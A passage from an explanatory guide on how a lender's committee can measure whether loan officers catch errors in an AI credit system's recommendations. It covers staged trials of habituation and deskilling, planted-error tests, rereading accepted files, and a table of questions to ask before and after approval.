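| Have had recommendations from the start | 87% |
| Had recommendations until now, then lost them | 84% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 4 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change due to repeated use, here −3 points. Together they make the global effect, which is the lender's gain from the system by month three, here 1 point. A one-day test would have measured only the immediate effect, which is four times as large. The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the recommendations with those who never had them. Here it is −2 points, which suggests that the first group's own judgement has got worse.

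Officers may instead do worse on the first day because the screen is unfamiliar, then improve. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before live use. If an early benefit fades, they suggest refresher training or showing recommendations only where they help. Officers may have become too trusting or stopped paying attention to the system. The figures alone don't show why the benefit faded, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews.

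Habits can also distort trials that randomise case by case, as the court trial did. Suppose constant use makes officers agree with the lender's system 20 percentage points more often. Because the system is right nine times out of ten, the extra agreement raises accuracy by 16 points. If officers see recommendations for only half their cases and so develop half the habit, the trial underestimates the gain by 8 points. The same habit makes officers accept more wrong recommendations, so accuracy can rise while they catch fewer errors. Researchers looked for carry-over between cases in the court trial and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak.

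Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a staged rollout in which some people always have the system, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. With four periods, this takes eight patterns, so the lender would have only one officer per pattern and couldn't tell the pattern's effect from that officer's habits. In a simulation of growing automation bias, this design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habits were strong, and more than about 3,700 when they were weak.

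For small groups, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each person either always or never has the system. The lender could have four randomly chosen officers start using the system in January and the other four in April, and give all eight the same short test of planted errors each month. The estimate would be rough, but it would show whether the first group's catch rate was falling. If officers influence each other by discussing the system, a larger lender could randomise whole branches instead.

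### Monitoring after approval

Once the system is in full use, the lender has no comparison group without it, but it can still estimate both rates by rereading files. The earlier quarterly sample, scaled up to all 3,000 cases, suggests that officers corrected about 179 errors and missed about 90. The hit rate is 179 / (179 + 90), or 67%, and the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

The estimate of 90 missed errors is scaled up from a single accepted file with an error, so the hit rate would have been 50% if the reviewer had found two such files and 100% if the reviewer had found none. The lender should therefore reread many more acceptances than overrides. Rereading 300 randomly chosen acceptances a quarter would take 25 hours at five minutes each, and the sample would include about 13 missed errors at the example month's rate.

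Between these reviews, the software can track how many credit records officers open and how long they spend on each file. A drop in either may be an early sign that they are checking less, though they may also have become more efficient. A planted-error test can help distinguish the two.

Langer, Lazar and Baum do not settle how often organisations should repeat such tests, but they mention system updates and staff changes as possible times to do so. The lender would have had good reason to run one in the week in April when its supplier changed the credit record search.

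### What the committee should ask for

| Question | Before approval | Each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors do officers catch? | Hit rate for planted errors, by type and direction | Hit rate from reread files, and the latest planted-error test |
| How many good outputs do they spoil? | False-alarm rate on the same files | False-alarm rate from reread overrides |
| Do officers add anything? | Mistakes by officers with AI, officers alone and the AI alone | Mistakes by officers with AI and the AI alone on a random sample |
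| Does the result last? | A trial of several months, or approval that expires | The trend since approval, including new officers |
| Can the lender stop the system? | Results of one drill, with times | Progress on the faults it exposed, and a new drill each year |
| How reliable are these figures? | Number of errors and officers, with margins of error | The same, and any change of method |

Members should also ask for the results by applicant group, although the numbers will often be too small for firm conclusions. If only ten of the planted errors involve sole traders, catching one more or one fewer changes the detection rate for that group by ten percentage points.

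The committee should agree in advance how it will respond to a bad result. It might decide that if officers catch fewer than 30% of errors for any type of application in two successive tests, the software will hide recommendations for that type until the cause is fixed. Without such a rule, members may explain away a low figure because everyone has got used to the system.

They also need to be ready to learn that officers do no better than the AI alone. In that case, asking all eight officers to look harder at all 1,000 applications is unlikely to help much. The committee could instead have the officers spend more time on the types of application where the test shows they correct more errors than they introduce.
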